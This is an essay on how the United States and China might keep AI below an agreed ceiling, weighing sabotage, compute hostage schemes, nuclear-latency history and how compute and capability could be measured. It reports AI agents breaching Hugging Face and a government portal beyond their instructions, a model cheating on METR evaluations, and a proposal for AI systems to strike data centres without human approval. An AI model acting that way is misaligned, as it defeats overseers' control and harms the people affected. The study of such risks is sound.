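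A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both firms could advance at speed *g*, the same speed as safety. But each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, *L*, so each is tempted to race ahead. With full speed set to 1, a firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. If safety moves at half of full speed and the delay is six months, that lead is three months of full-speed progress.

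Whether pacing can last depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous a race would be:

- if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race however quickly they can observe each other;
- if λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last, but only if the delay is short enough;
- if λ is (1 − *g*)α or more, pacing can last whatever the delay.

In the middle range, each firm paces until it sees its rival break away, then races permanently. The longest delay this arrangement can survive depends heavily on the danger, λ. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. If we also assume, for simplicity, that the danger is constant once AI has moved ahead of safety, the middle range runs from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1. Pacing can then survive a delay about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

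More danger therefore always helps the firms cooperate, whereas in Gan's game too much of it destroys the threat that keeps the agreement together. Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger depends only on how far the leading firm has gone, so a firm that races alone is in as much danger as if both had raced. Gan assumes that a lone sprint is half as dangerous as a race between two. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits better if the main danger is that any superintelligence would escape control, and Gan's fits better if it is that two rivals would rush each other.

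Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their unreleased models. Two governments could do the same with inspectors, but each would have to let its main rival's representatives, or people that rival trusted, into its most valuable laboratories. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that gets ahead earns more until a disaster happens but never eliminates its competitor, so the model probably understates how tempting a secret sprint towards superintelligence would be.

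### Sabotaging a rival's project

Restarting a programme is a weak response to a sprint that takes days or weeks. A country could instead attack its rival's project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that this threat could keep the peace. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks and, if those failed, perhaps with missile strikes on data centres.

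The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state using MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, relying on what its spies have found. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is feasible because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and sabotage. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, with or without a treaty.

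AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes the claim about spying. Chips and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington because much of its performance came from better algorithms. Progress could also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and they would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. Spying could cause a crisis, since an agent sent to monitor a project is hard to tell from one sent to steal it. And a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it.

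A state could then miss a real sprint and lose everything it hoped to protect, or it could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a sprint and attack. The article describes how fear of the first mistake could lead to the second. If each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to superintelligence, each has a reason to strike first.

Even with good intelligence, many alarms would be false, because real sprints would presumably be rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival starts a sprint in 2 per cent of years, and that the monitoring system detects 90 per cent of sprints and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would be real. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, about 65 per cent would be real. A government might reasonably order more inspections on those odds, but they would be a weaker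 justification for attacking a nuclear power's data centres.

The proponents of MAIM anticipated some of this. They want the two governments to communicate, to develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from those that only serve customers, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They expect AI-assisted verification to help if development later spreads across smaller sites. AI Frontiers replies that such tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

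Under an agreed ceiling, sabotage would no longer depend on spying alone, because governments would have declared their data centres, inspectors could visit them, and both sides would know what counted as a violation. This would work best if the ceiling were far below superintelligence, since a suspicious government would then have time to investigate. If the ceiling were just below superintelligence, a government might have to strike within weeks of the first ambiguous sign.

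MAIM could also undermine a ceiling. Each country would want to harden, hide or disperse its projects to protect them from sabotage, and each of those steps would make inspection harder. Without a treaty, neither country would have promised to avoid them.

### Holding each other's data centres hostage

Plan A tries to deter a quick sprint by giving each country the means, in advance, to destroy the other's computing power, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. According to Davidson's Forethought essay on dry tinder, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need similar messages from the United States. A country that caught the other cheating could withhold the messages and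 destroy the data centres.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, presents this as a way to make progress reversible. According to a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the countries would lose the computing power they had built under the deal if it broke down. They would keep older chips in storage, in roughly the quantities they owned before the deal. In principle, the computing power accumulated over the years of the deal would then not speed up a sprint.

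One clear advantage of the arrangement over MAIM is that withholding messages is quicker than an air strike and kills nobody. If the chips could be switched on again, a government that received an ambiguous alarm could also stop its rival's for a few days while inspectors investigated. The other government would presumably do the same in return, but both could tolerate a short interruption more easily than a bombing.

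The first of Davidson's three doubts about the scheme concerns detection. By 2040 a sprint might take only days, so a monitoring system that needed several days to notice one would be too slow. By then the cheating country might have copied its new systems and methods somewhere safe, giving it a long head start in rebuilding. The monitoring system would also have to withstand a determined government with millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses. Davidson suggests that every country's AI should refuse to help with such work, but concedes that this is awkward, since the people improving the system need to study its weaknesses too.

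Physically destroying the data centres could also take too long. A country planning to cheat could prepare to defend the sites or interfere with the means of shutting them down. Davidson proposes keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres and from the countries that host them. That becomes harder if a third power, such as Europe, catches up. Europe would have to put some sites within America's reach and some within China's. Neither could then destroy all of Europe's computing power alone, so the United States would have to rely on China for part of its own protection, and China and Europe might cheat together.

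Davidson worries most that a government would choose not to retaliate. Fear of retaliation deters attacks in a nuclear stand-off, but under mutually assured compute destruction it would deter the honest country from punishing the cheat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own. Both countries would keep their data centres if China did nothing or joined the race. A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, also points out that each side can destroy the other's computing power only if it accepts losing its own.

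Suppose a government thinks that letting the race continue carries a probability *p* of losing everything it values, and that retaliating would mean losing a share *k* of what it values. If retaliation removed the danger completely, the government should retaliate only when *p* is greater than *k*. If the cheating country had already saved enough that half of the danger would remain, *p* would have to be more than twice *k*.

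Retaliation would cost more as the plan went on. Davidson argues that destroying only data centres would not be enough by the late 2030s, because a cheat with automated factories could soon replace them. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which Plan A would confine to zones within the other's reach, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. A government that put *p* at 20 per cent might carry out the threat in 2031, with *k* at 5 per cent, and refuse in 2039, with *k* at 40 per cent. Safety research would presumably be lowering *p* over the same years. The threat would therefore become less believable over time, even though sprints would be getting faster and the need to deter them greater.

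The threat would also constrain the two countries unequally. By 2040, the American advantage in computing power would have shrunk from ten to one to less than two to one. If both countries then lost everything they had built since the deal, they would fall back on their stored chips, and the advantage would return to ten to one. Washington would therefore lose less than Beijing by carrying out the threat. An American president who understood this might doubt that China would ever carry it out.

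Plan A describes how a country might cheat by building a hidden programme beneath a Chinese hydroelectric dam, and concludes that it would probably fail. Another argument for the plan is that a secret stock of, say, 100,000 chips would matter little beside the enormous legal stocks of both countries, whereas it might give its owner an important lead if governments dismantled the chip industry. This argument holds for competition between legal and illegal projects, but not for a sprint that finished before the legal projects could respond.

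These replies mostly concern whether cheating would be worthwhile, but Davidson worries most about the people who would have to punish it. Plan A's list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and a leader who decides to press ahead and dares the world to stop him. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing how governments would see each other's computing power without giving procedures for making decisions. Someone would still have to decide within days whether an unexplained reading was a violation or an accounting error. Davidson cites the chip company Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls as a hint of the pressure a president would face if asked to destroy much of the economy.

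Davidson suggests overcoming this hesitation by taking the decision away from people as the stock of chips grows. Highly reliable AI systems would bomb the data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. A country that cheated could then no longer hope that the other would be too afraid to retaliate. But a false alarm would destroy both countries' data centres, and nobody could stop it. The proposal would also contradict the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

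## What nuclear-threshold states show about stopping one step short

If two rivals both stopped just below an AI ceiling, each would know that the other could cross it quickly. Some governments already face a version of this problem with nuclear weapons. Japan, Brazil and several other countries could build them but have not, a condition called nuclear latency. Strategists call those closest to a bomb "threshold states" and have long disagreed about whether rivals in that position are safer than rivals with finished weapons.

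### The fear of a race to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling, who had written about this problem in 1962, returned to it in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), asking what would happen if a major war threatened after every nuclear power had disarmed. Governments would still know how to build a bomb, and they might still have the materials, since the plutonium for one would fit in a freezer compartment. Schelling expected responsible governments to keep some material within reach and to assume that others had done the same.

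On this view, a schedule of how many weapons a country could build, and how soon, describes a nuclear power better than whether it "has the bomb." Schelling wrote that Switzerland, similarly, did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States needed about five years to make its first two nuclear weapons, while India, which has already made some, might need a few weeks.

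If war looked likely, governments would therefore rush to rebuild their nuclear weapons. Schelling thought the first to succeed could use its few bombs to destroy its rival's laboratories and stocks while it built more. It could also threaten a nuclear attack unless the rival let inspectors dismantle its programme, or kill the rival's leaders and demand surrender. Each government would think it was defending itself. The former nuclear powers would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans", and any war could become a nuclear war. Schelling also allowed for a less violent possibility, in which the rivals agreed to rebuild small arsenals together, under the inspections they had set up for disarmament.

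Armies mobilising in 1914 had a similar problem. Germany planned to win its main battles before Russia could finish assembling its larger army, so Russian mobilisation gave Germany a reason to attack at once. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation*, 2026) that the worst confrontation is one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and lose if it is slow.

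Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, warned in 1960 that a country ahead in a rearmament race might feel it was performing a public service by stopping its opponent before a balance of terror returned. He also warned against disarming too far, because a few hidden bombs matter little when both sides have large arsenals but a great deal when nobody else has any. Supporters of Plan A make a similar argument about secret stocks of chips.

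### Could the ability to build a bomb deter?

Other strategists hoped that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would keep the peace. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for controlling atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would have run the dangerous plants and spread them among the major countries. If one government had seized the plants on its soil, the others would have seized theirs, so nobody would have gained by going first.

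Plan A also relies on where countries put their facilities, but an honest country that punished a cheating one would probably lose its own data centres. Under the 1946 plan, the honest country would have gained a bomb factory by responding, so its threat to respond would have been easier to believe.

The writer Jonathan Schell revived the idea in 1984, proposing a world in which "factory would deter factory". In 1997 the political scientist Michael Mazarr edited a book on a more concrete version, virtual nuclear arsenals, in which countries would take their weapons apart but keep the pieces so they could rebuild a few dozen within days or weeks. A government that cheated would soon face a rival with bombs of its own. Mazarr thought a race to reassemble weapons would be less dangerous than Schelling feared, because governments were very unlikely to plan to fire each one as soon as it was ready.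 Ford, a former American official, doubts that a written plan would restrain a government that saw a brief chance to win.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who believed that nuclear weapons had helped to keep the peace, rejected virtual arsenals. He argued that only finished weapons deter, and that countries would worry constantly about whether they could rearm as fast as their rivals. Arsenals that could survive an attack had removed the temptation to strike first, and he thought virtual arsenals would bring it back. An aggressor might also seize a city such as Hamburg, and by the time its victim had rebuilt some bombs, few people would think the city worth a nuclear war.

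Charles Glaser, another political scientist, has argued that very small arsenals are less stable than large ones, because a few extra weapons can change the balance. Schelling cited Glaser as one of the few specialists who had openly questioned the goal of complete nuclear disarmament.

### Whether a few bombs would decide the matter

The race Schelling describes is dangerous mainly if the winner can use a few bombs to do something its rival cannot undo. Virtual arsenals work only if a country can still rebuild its weapons after being attacked. Both arguments therefore depend on how much a small first arsenal could damage the rival's ability to catch up.

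Suppose a country needs five things to rearm (bomb material, an assembly plant, missiles, transport and a command system) and keeps each at two sites. An attacker could stop the whole process with two bombs by destroying both sites for any one of the five. If the country instead had ten complete production lines in ten places, the attacker would need ten bombs. Ford similarly argues that an attacker has to destroy either the missile or the submarine to stop a missile at sea, but could stop a dismantled arsenal at many points. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think countries could protect their rebuilding programmes in deep tunnels. Ford replies that the whole system would have to survive and work together, which is harder than protecting its parts.

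Missile defences could help or hurt. Schell thought they might stop the few untested weapons a cheat could build in secret, giving its victims time to rearm. But if the cheat had good defences too, its victims' first few missiles might not get through, and their threat to rearm would deter it less.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, doubts that a handful of bombs would be decisive. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, the Confederate capital, but the war ended only when it had surrounded the Confederate armies. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but Bollfrass thinks a small number would be poor at defeating armies. Countries that had agreed to disarm would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. Bollfrass assumes that relations between the United States and Russia would already have improved, since otherwise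 they would never have disarmed.

The historical evidence is thin. The only country to use nuclear weapons in war used them against an enemy that had none and was already losing. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, criticises both Schelling and Waltz for assuming that lessons from the past will hold in very different conditions. The same criticism applies to people who expect virtual arsenals to be safe.

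### Four histories of stopping short

Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military governments in the 1970s, and both worked on enriching uranium outside international inspection. They settled a dispute over river dams in 1979, and civilian governments then began to open their programmes to each other. Brazil's president visited Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentina's president visited Brazil's the next year. In 1991 they agreed to ban nuclear explosives and set up a joint agency, ABACC, under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

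Brazil and Argentina still keep some secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Brazil still enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, but Argentina has not treated this as the start of a race. Neither country was close to a bomb when they made their agreement, so their success is better evidence about rivals that stop early than about rivals that stop one step short.

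**India and Pakistan** were much closer to having weapons. In 1993 the American intelligence chief James Woolsey judged that both could assemble them "within a very short period of time", and Ford quotes him as saying there was little difference between having assembled weapons and being able to assemble them within days. In May 1998 India tested several bombs, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. Latency did not stop India from testing first, as Schell might have hoped it would, and Pakistan rushed to catch up, as Schelling would have predicted. But India did not attack Pakistan's nuclear sites before Pakistan tested, perhaps partly because neither side could be sure of destroying every weapon the other might already have.

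Japan has stayed near the threshold for decades. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The roughly 8.6 tonnes in Japan would make about 1,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each, the IAEA's planning figure. Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a usable weapon range from months to several years. Japan's neighbours complain about the plutonium, but none has attacked its plants.

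Japan also gets some political benefit from its position. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to confirm the American promise to defend Japan. Foreign Minister Taro Aso then said Japan was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons. Ford calls this a kind of "proto-deterrence", in which an ally benefits from Washington's fear that it might build a bomb.

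In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) argues that latency is most useful to a country that can make bomb material, can reassure others that it does not intend to build a weapon, and has enough at stake to make its threats believable. Fuhrmann thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to meet all three conditions.

### How Iran's margin shrank from a year to days

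Iran is the clearest case of a threshold state whose rivals did not feel safe. Breakout time usually means how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the months or more needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon.

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran agreed to limit its centrifuges and uranium stock and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and by 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

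The time fell so far because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the useful isotope, so centrifuges have to remove a lot of other material to concentrate it. The table gives the work, in separative work units (the industry's standard measure), needed to make 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, about enough for one bomb. It assumes 5,000 of Iran's older centrifuges, close to the number the deal let Iran run, each doing 0.9 units a year.

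| Starting material | Work needed (units) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 4,800 | 13 months |
| Uranium at the deal's limit (3.67%) | about 1,700 | 4½ months |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | about 56 | 4½ days |

The deal also limited Iran's stock of 3.67 per cent enriched uranium to slightly less than a third of what a bomb would need. Allowing for that stock, the calculation gives about ten months, close to the official estimate. These times exclude reconnecting the machines, which would have added some weeks. Iran could therefore obey the most visible rule, not to build a bomb, while almost all of the safety margin disappeared.

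American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan that the IAEA has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

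The attacks also ended most inspections by the IAEA, whose inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost every day. By November 2026 the agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the agency could not rule out that nuclear material had been diverted from peaceful uses. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

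The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran in late February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes in mid-November (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Grossi has proposed a gradual return of inspectors, but they have made only one visit since June 2025, to a power station.

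It is unclear whether the strikes moved Iran further from a bomb. They destroyed much of its equipment, and President Trump said in 2025 that they had "obliterated" the programme. But the uranium that took the most work to produce may have survived, and outsiders now know much less about it. Iran also has a stronger reason to want a weapon than before.

### What separated the calm cases from the crises

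| Countries | Time to a bomb | Inspection | Outside protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, since 1991 | Probably years | By each other and the IAEA | Little | No crisis |
| Japan | Months to years | By the IAEA | American alliance | No crisis |
| India and Pakistan, early 1990s | Days or weeks | None at weapons sites | Little | Both tested in 1998 |
| Iran, 2016–18 | About a year for the uranium | By the IAEA, very closely | None | No attack |
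| Iran, mid-2025 | Days or weeks for the uranium | By the IAEA, with gaps | None | Attacked |

A short breakout time alone does not seem to cause an attack. Japan's plutonium has alarmed its neighbours much less than Iran's uranium alarmed Israel, mainly because of what rivals believe about each country's intentions. Japan renounced nuclear weapons in 1967 and has declared its stocks. Iran hid enrichment plants until others exposed them, and its leaders have often called for an end to Israel. A long breakout time matters most when rivals distrust each other, because it gives them time to check their suspicions before they have to act.

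Inspections help rivals judge intentions, but they did not protect Iran from attack. Military action followed critical IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. In November 2026 the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this might tempt inspectors to spy. Schelling noticed a related problem with storing warheads separately from their missiles, since inspecting the stores would reveal their locations to an attacker. A government that expects inspections to help its enemies choose targets has good reason to hide things from inspectors.

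Outside security guarantees seem to help by reducing a country's need for its own bomb. Japan, for example, has American protection. The Arms Control Association's *A Stress Test for the NPT* warns that if that protection fails, some states might build nuclear weapons or position themselves to get them quickly. Argentina and Brazil stopped short of building weapons without much outside protection, but they had no serious quarrel left.

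There are few cases, and the helpful conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The helpful conditions fit those that *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher, 2017) sets for reducing arsenals safely. No country should have a compelling reason to strike first, gain from restarting the arms race, or want to join it, and relations should be able to recover from shocks. Iran and its enemies were in the opposite situation, since each step one side took for its own safety made the other less secure.

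### How an AI ceiling would be different

Pakistan tested its own bombs only 17 days after India's tests, and India's head start did not make Pakistan's bombs less useful. A lead in superintelligence might be harder to overcome, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might improve its successors before the rival caught up. It might also find a way to disarm the rival, which a first bomb could not reliably do to an opponent with bombs of its own. Bollfrass's reply to Schelling, that a few bombs would not decide a war, is therefore less reassuring about superintelligence than about nuclear weapons.

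The United States and China have one advantage over Schelling's disarmed powers, which is that each would still have its nuclear arsenal if the other crossed the ceiling. Each should therefore be less desperate to cross first, unless it believed superintelligence could soon overcome its deterrent. Those arsenals also make an attack on the rival's data centres far more dangerous than Israel's attack on a country without nuclear weapons.

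Outsiders could tell how close Iran was because inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and calculate the work remaining to a known end point, as in the table above. AI has no known end point, so two governments could inspect the same data centre and honestly disagree about whether it was a month or ten years from the ceiling. That uncertainty might also discourage a sprint.

AI companies would also go on serving customers, hiring researchers and buying chips under a ceiling, so both countries would stay ready to exceed it. By contrast, Ford worries that a country with no nuclear weapons would struggle to keep the skills needed to rebuild them, since specialists retire and programmes decay. Supporters of virtual arsenals might welcome the AI industry's readiness, because an attacker would struggle to destroy an industry spread over many sites. But it is also close to the hair-trigger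 readiness that Schelling feared. Other countries might get no warning of a sprint inside a busy data centre, as they would if a closed plutonium plant restarted.

Commercial interests could also make governments slow to recognise a violation. David Kay, who led weapons inspections in Iraq, argued that officials often twist verification to avoid finding violations because they do not want to face the consequences. Allied inspectors did this when Germany rearmed between the world wars. Reppy and Kelleher add that weapons establishments become dedicated defenders of the status quo. AI companies are much richer than any nuclear laboratory, and several have said they want to build superintelligence.

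Neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally that could reassure it, as the United States reassures Japan. Their best model may be Argentina and Brazil, which relied mostly on watching each other. They took six years to get from their first joint declaration on nuclear policy, in 1985, to an agreement on mutual inspections, even though they had already settled their main dispute and their enrichment programmes were small and earned little money.

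## Gradual creep toward a vaguely defined ceiling

Iran went from the 2015 deal's enrichment limit of 3.67 per cent to 60 per cent in stages over 21 months. In July 2019 it let its uranium stock exceed the agreed amount and began enriching to about 4.5 per cent. It restarted enrichment at an underground plant that November, then reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent in April. Iranian officials announced most of these steps and said they could reverse them. Britain, France and Germany could have brought back United Nations sanctions, but did not move to do so until August 2025. The United States had left the deal first, which gave Iran an excuse, and perhaps no single step seemed worth ending what remained of the agreement.

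A country could approach an AI ceiling gradually, without a secret sprint. Strategists call this salami tactics, in which each step is too small to provoke a response but together the steps defeat the limit. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own parties, "like slices of salami".

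### How small steps defeat a limit

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, explained the method with a child whose parents have told it not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts its feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of it in the water. It starts to wade, then goes a little deeper, arguing that the depth averages out because it keeps coming back. Soon the parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight.

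The parents fail because nobody defined "in the water" and each move is only slightly different from one they have already accepted. Schelling thought most commitments have this weakness, some because governments leave them vague on purpose and others because nobody can define them in every detail. Even a government determined to defend its border will not go to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across it. It will always tolerate some trespass, and usually nobody knows exactly how much.

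A challenger can test a limit, for example by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If it meets resistance, it can call the incident an accident. Otherwise it can repeat the act on a larger scale and treat the first occasion as a precedent.

*Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin. After border clashes, the Soviet Union moves in a Red Army division to keep things calm. It then cuts the road to the city and calls this an exercise of sovereignty. As the city runs short of supplies, East Germany offers to provide them while Soviet tanks keep everyone else out. At each stage, Western governments have to ask whether this is an invasion, and the Soviet Union has taken West Berlin before they agree.

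A sensible government might let a rival creep up to the ceiling because no single step does enough harm to be worth punishing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's arrival at the ceiling would do the government 100 units of harm, and that punishing a violation would do it 15, through lost trade and a damaged agreement. The government would punish a rival that went the whole way at once. But if the rival took ten steps that each did 10 units of harm, the government would lose less by tolerating any one step than by punishing it, and would end up losing the full 100.

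A government that looked ahead would do better. If it thinks each tolerated step will lead to another with probability *c*, tolerating the first will cost it about 10/(1 − *c*) in all. That is more than 15 when *c* is above one third, so even a moderate chance of further steps is reason to punish the first. If the government also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the step was an innocent mistake, *c* has to be above two thirds to justify punishment. The rival therefore gains by making each step look accidental and unlikely to be repeated.

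This fits the conditions that Maass says make salami tactics attractive to an expanding state. Retaliation would be costly, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, the seizure is easy, and the challenger can calm fears that it will seize more later.

### Which limits challengers test

Each slice is a fait accompli, a gain that the challenger takes, leaving its opponent to accept it or escalate. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Is Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman of Georgia State University said that states get what they want through brute force, coercion or faits accomplis, and that faits accomplis are much more common than the other two. Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), and found that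 coercion had won territory far less often.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* describes how large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Challengers before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, whereas today they more often take a small area and then try to avoid a war. They therefore mostly test limits where they doubt that a small breach would bring a large response.

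According to the slides from Altman's talk, published by NSI (2018), a threat that is credible against an outright attack may not be credible against a fait accompli. A treaty that relies on the threat of a very large response could have the same problem. A threat to destroy data centres might stop a country from openly building superintelligence, but nobody would expect a government to carry it out over a training run 20 per cent above the limit. The same slides describe a clear public statement of the line as "no panacea".

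Creep can happen without orders from leaders. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land rarely explains why states seize small areas. They trace many attempts to careerism inside armies, whose members gain from being seen to take territory. AI companies have a similar and probably stronger incentive, since announcing a more capable model can win them customers and investors. If an American or Chinese company went slightly past a limit, its own government might learn of it from the announcement, and would then have to decide whether to punish a national champion for a small success.

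### Why AI is easy to creep forward with

Advances in AI are harder to reverse than territorial gains, because researchers cannot unlearn a training method, and if a country deletes a model, its rival has no reliable way to check that nobody kept a copy. This makes it much more important to respond to the first small advance. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from "compellence", which aims to make someone act. Telling a rival to stop is simpler than telling it to go back, which raises the question of how far. A government that had tolerated three small advances and objected to the fourth would have to say which methods its rival should give up, by when, and how anyone would know that it had.

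AI also makes it easier to believe a claim that a violation was an accident, because such accidents do happen. After the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. A government that blamed a violation on an AI system exceeding its instructions might well be telling the truth.

The greatest difficulty is that there is no agreed test for superintelligence, or even an agreed vocabulary. Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but neither government has given much detail (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong). Four days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* had warned that AI might threaten human survival in a *zhineng baofa*. The phrase can mean "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take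 it more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.

Negotiators would have to replace the word "superintelligence" with something inspectors could measure. The most likely proxies are the computation used in training, scores on capability tests, and the share of AI research that AI does itself. A country could gradually exceed a limit on any of them.

### Counting computation

Computation is the easiest proxy to check, but the link between computation and capability changes every year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

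The next table shows how many times more computation a developer would have needed at the start to get what a fixed cap allows later.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Threefold | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Sixfold | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |

MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a fifth of the compute OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer that obeyed the cap could match that model after about 18 months. It would take about 11 months at sixfold a year and 28 months at twofold. Scher and colleagues warn that models trained at the limit when an agreement starts might be "much more" capable than models trained at that scale today.

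The estimates rely on data that end in 2023, which is old for a field that moves this fast, and they cover only the main training of a model. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys what developers can do afterwards, such as giving a model tools or having it choose the best of several answers. Most of the methods surveyed improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Where a method needed further training, it typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A cap on training would do little to limit these gains.

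Lawyers could also argue about which computation counts toward the limit. A company might use an old model to write the training data for a new one and leave the old model's computation out of the total. It might train a model up to the limit, use it for a year, then train it further and call the further training a new project. A careful treaty could close each of these gaps, but probably only after someone had exploited the gap.

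### Testing what a system can do

A limit on capability would avoid these problems by measuring what the two countries care about. The best-known measure is the time horizon published by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do them.

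METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable such a measure can be. The model sometimes cheated on the tasks, and METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust. Under a treaty banning models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could have been well under the limit or at more than six times the limit, depending on the scoring.

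The gap between 11 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that time horizons have doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule made a difference of about a year and a half of progress, more than enough to cause a dispute between two governments that prefer different rules.

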